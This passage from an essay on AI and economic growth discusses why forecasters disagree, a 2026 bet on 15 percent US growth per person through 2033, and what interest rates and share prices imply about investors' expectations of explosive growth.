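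Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) recounts this tournament and a follow-up in which 22 people spent 20 to 80 hours each studying the opposing case. They had to summarise it to their opponents' satisfaction, but their forecasts still did not converge. The essay, written by a sceptic about explosive growth, concludes that the arguments on both sides are weak. A growth model such as Jones and Tonetti's produces an explosion under some assumptions and ordinary growth under others, so readers choose the assumptions that fit their existing beliefs, which come from a lifetime of experience that has almost nothing to do with AI.

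Simple probability shows why weak evidence leaves such a gap. Suppose a new fact is twice as likely to appear if the world is heading for 15 percent growth as if it is not. Someone who gave that growth a 2.5 percent chance should now give it about 5 percent, and someone who gave it 25 percent should now give it 40, which leaves them further apart in percentage points. Bringing the sceptic up to 25 percent would take evidence 13 times as likely in the fast-growing world as in the other.

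This explanation fits Moll and Imas well. They accept the evidence about AI's abilities that impresses technologists, but they barely change their growth forecast because they doubt that these abilities will quickly turn into output. The explanation fits less well when people disagree about a date they can check soon, as Bayesian Investor and Jones do about robots.

### A bet on 15 percent growth

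In August 2026 Moll and four other people bet on this disagreement, on terms recorded in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 on fast growth, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each. Moll staked $40,000 and Andrew Ho $200,000 against it. The fast-growth side therefore risks $60,000 to win $240,000, odds of 4 to 1.

The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US output per person, after inflation, is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Using the earlier peak means that a rebound from a recession does not count. If output per person fell from 100 to 90 and then recovered to 104 a year later, it would have grown by almost 16 percent in that year but would be only 4 percent above its previous peak.

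The threshold is high. Anthropic's extreme scenario, with total growth of 15.4 percent in 2030, would only narrowly pass it after subtracting population growth. The fast-growth side would lose even if the economy grew by 14 percent a year, which would make it two and a half times as large after seven years. A win for Moll and Ho would therefore be weak evidence against Amodei's figure of 10 to 15 percent. It would be strong evidence against the advice of Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas to plan for an economy that doubles in a year during the 2030s, if he meant early in that decade.

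The document gives 20 percent as the "implied probability" of fast growth, which is the chance at which neither side expects to gain. If the chance of fast growth is $p$, someone who stakes one dollar on it expects to win $4p$ and lose $1-p$, and the two are equal when $p$ is 0.2. MacAskill could want the bet whether he believes the chance is 25 percent or 70 percent, and Moll could want it whether he believes it is 15 percent or 1 percent. The odds show only that their beliefs probably lie on opposite sides of 20 percent.

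Even that inference assumes a dollar is worth the same to both sides whatever happens. If the economy grew by 15 percent a year, they might be so much richer that a dollar mattered half as much to them. The break-even probability would then be 33 percent, and someone who gave fast growth a 25 percent chance should refuse to bet on it. A person who expected AI to take their job might value the winnings more than usual and bet on fast growth even if they gave it less than a 20 percent chance.

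The parties removed some other distortions by adjusting the payments for inflation and not requiring anyone to lock up money until 2034. Others remain, because the bet relies on the losers' honour, people like winning arguments in public, and MacAskill's winnings would go to charity. Nobody would be paid after a catastrophe that killed everyone, so the odds also leave out the outcome that most worries some believers in fast growth.

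### What interest rates imply

Millions of investors make a similar bet when they lend money for decades. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so interest rates should rise when they expect fast growth. The standard formula is:

$$r = \rho + \theta g$$

Here $r$ is the interest rate after inflation, $g$ is expected growth in consumption per person, $\rho$ measures impatience, and $\theta$ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. The table sets $\rho$ at 1 percent.

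| Expected growth per person | Interest rate if $\theta$ is 0.5 | If $\theta$ is 1 | If $\theta$ is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 2 percent | 3 percent | 5 percent |
| 5 percent | 3.5 percent | 6 percent | 11 percent |
| 15 percent | 8.5 percent | 16 percent | 31 percent |

Fear of extinction should also raise interest rates, because people have less reason to save if they may not live to spend the money. A 1 percent yearly chance of extinction raises the rate by about one percentage point. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish used this reasoning to argue that markets expected neither explosive growth nor extinction from AI within 30 years. In 2025 the US government still paid only about 2.5 percent above inflation on 30-year bonds. With $\theta$ at 1, that corresponds to expected growth of 1.5 percent a year.

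Bond prices are much more useful for ruling out that investors are confident of fast growth than for ruling out that they see a modest chance of it. Suppose growth will be 2 percent for ten years and may then rise to 15 percent for the following twenty. With $\theta$ at 1, the 30-year rate would be about 8.6 percentage points higher than without the acceleration if investors were certain of it, but only about 0.7 points higher if they gave it a 20 percent chance. Investors value money most in futures where they are poor, so a bond's price depends mainly on the slow-growth outcome. Government borrowing, ageing and central bank policy can easily move long-term rates by 0.7 points.

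Economists also disagree about whether savers respond to average growth. Workers who expect AI to replace them may save more, which lowers interest rates, even if the country as a whole will be richer. Long-run rates fall in Caballero's model of the AI boom but rise in Wachter and Wachter's. If the market is wrong, few people can correct it. An investor who bets on rising rates may lose money for years before growth accelerates, and then profit when the money is least useful.

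### Why rising share prices are ambiguous

Faster growth raises companies' future profits, but it also raises the interest rate at which investors discount them. In the simplest model, with $\theta$ at 1, the two effects cancel, and the ratio of share prices to current dividends does not change. With $\theta$ at 2 and $\rho$ at 1 percent, a rise in expected growth from 2 to 5 percent would halve that ratio. High share prices are therefore not straightforward evidence that investors expect explosive growth. The 4 percent yearly chance of a productivity jump that Wachter and Wachter infer from share prices depends on their model of how investors discount the future.

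People who expect transformation nevertheless tend to buy shares. Tyler Cowen has challenged those who worry about AI risk to say how they would invest based on their beliefs. Yglesias (2026) answers in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* that the advice he hears from them is mostly to buy, including shares in the chip maker Nvidia and options that pay off if the whole market rises sharply. Like the optimists, they expect AI to become extremely powerful, and the chance of extinction hardly affects their investments because nobody would be alive to collect the returns.

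Such purchases are bets on who will earn AI's profits as much as on total growth. If Nvidia took a large part of a modest gain, its shares could rise sharply while the economy grew by 3 percent. Today's shareholders could also do poorly in an economy growing by 10 percent, if competition passed the gains to customers or new companies replaced the current leaders.
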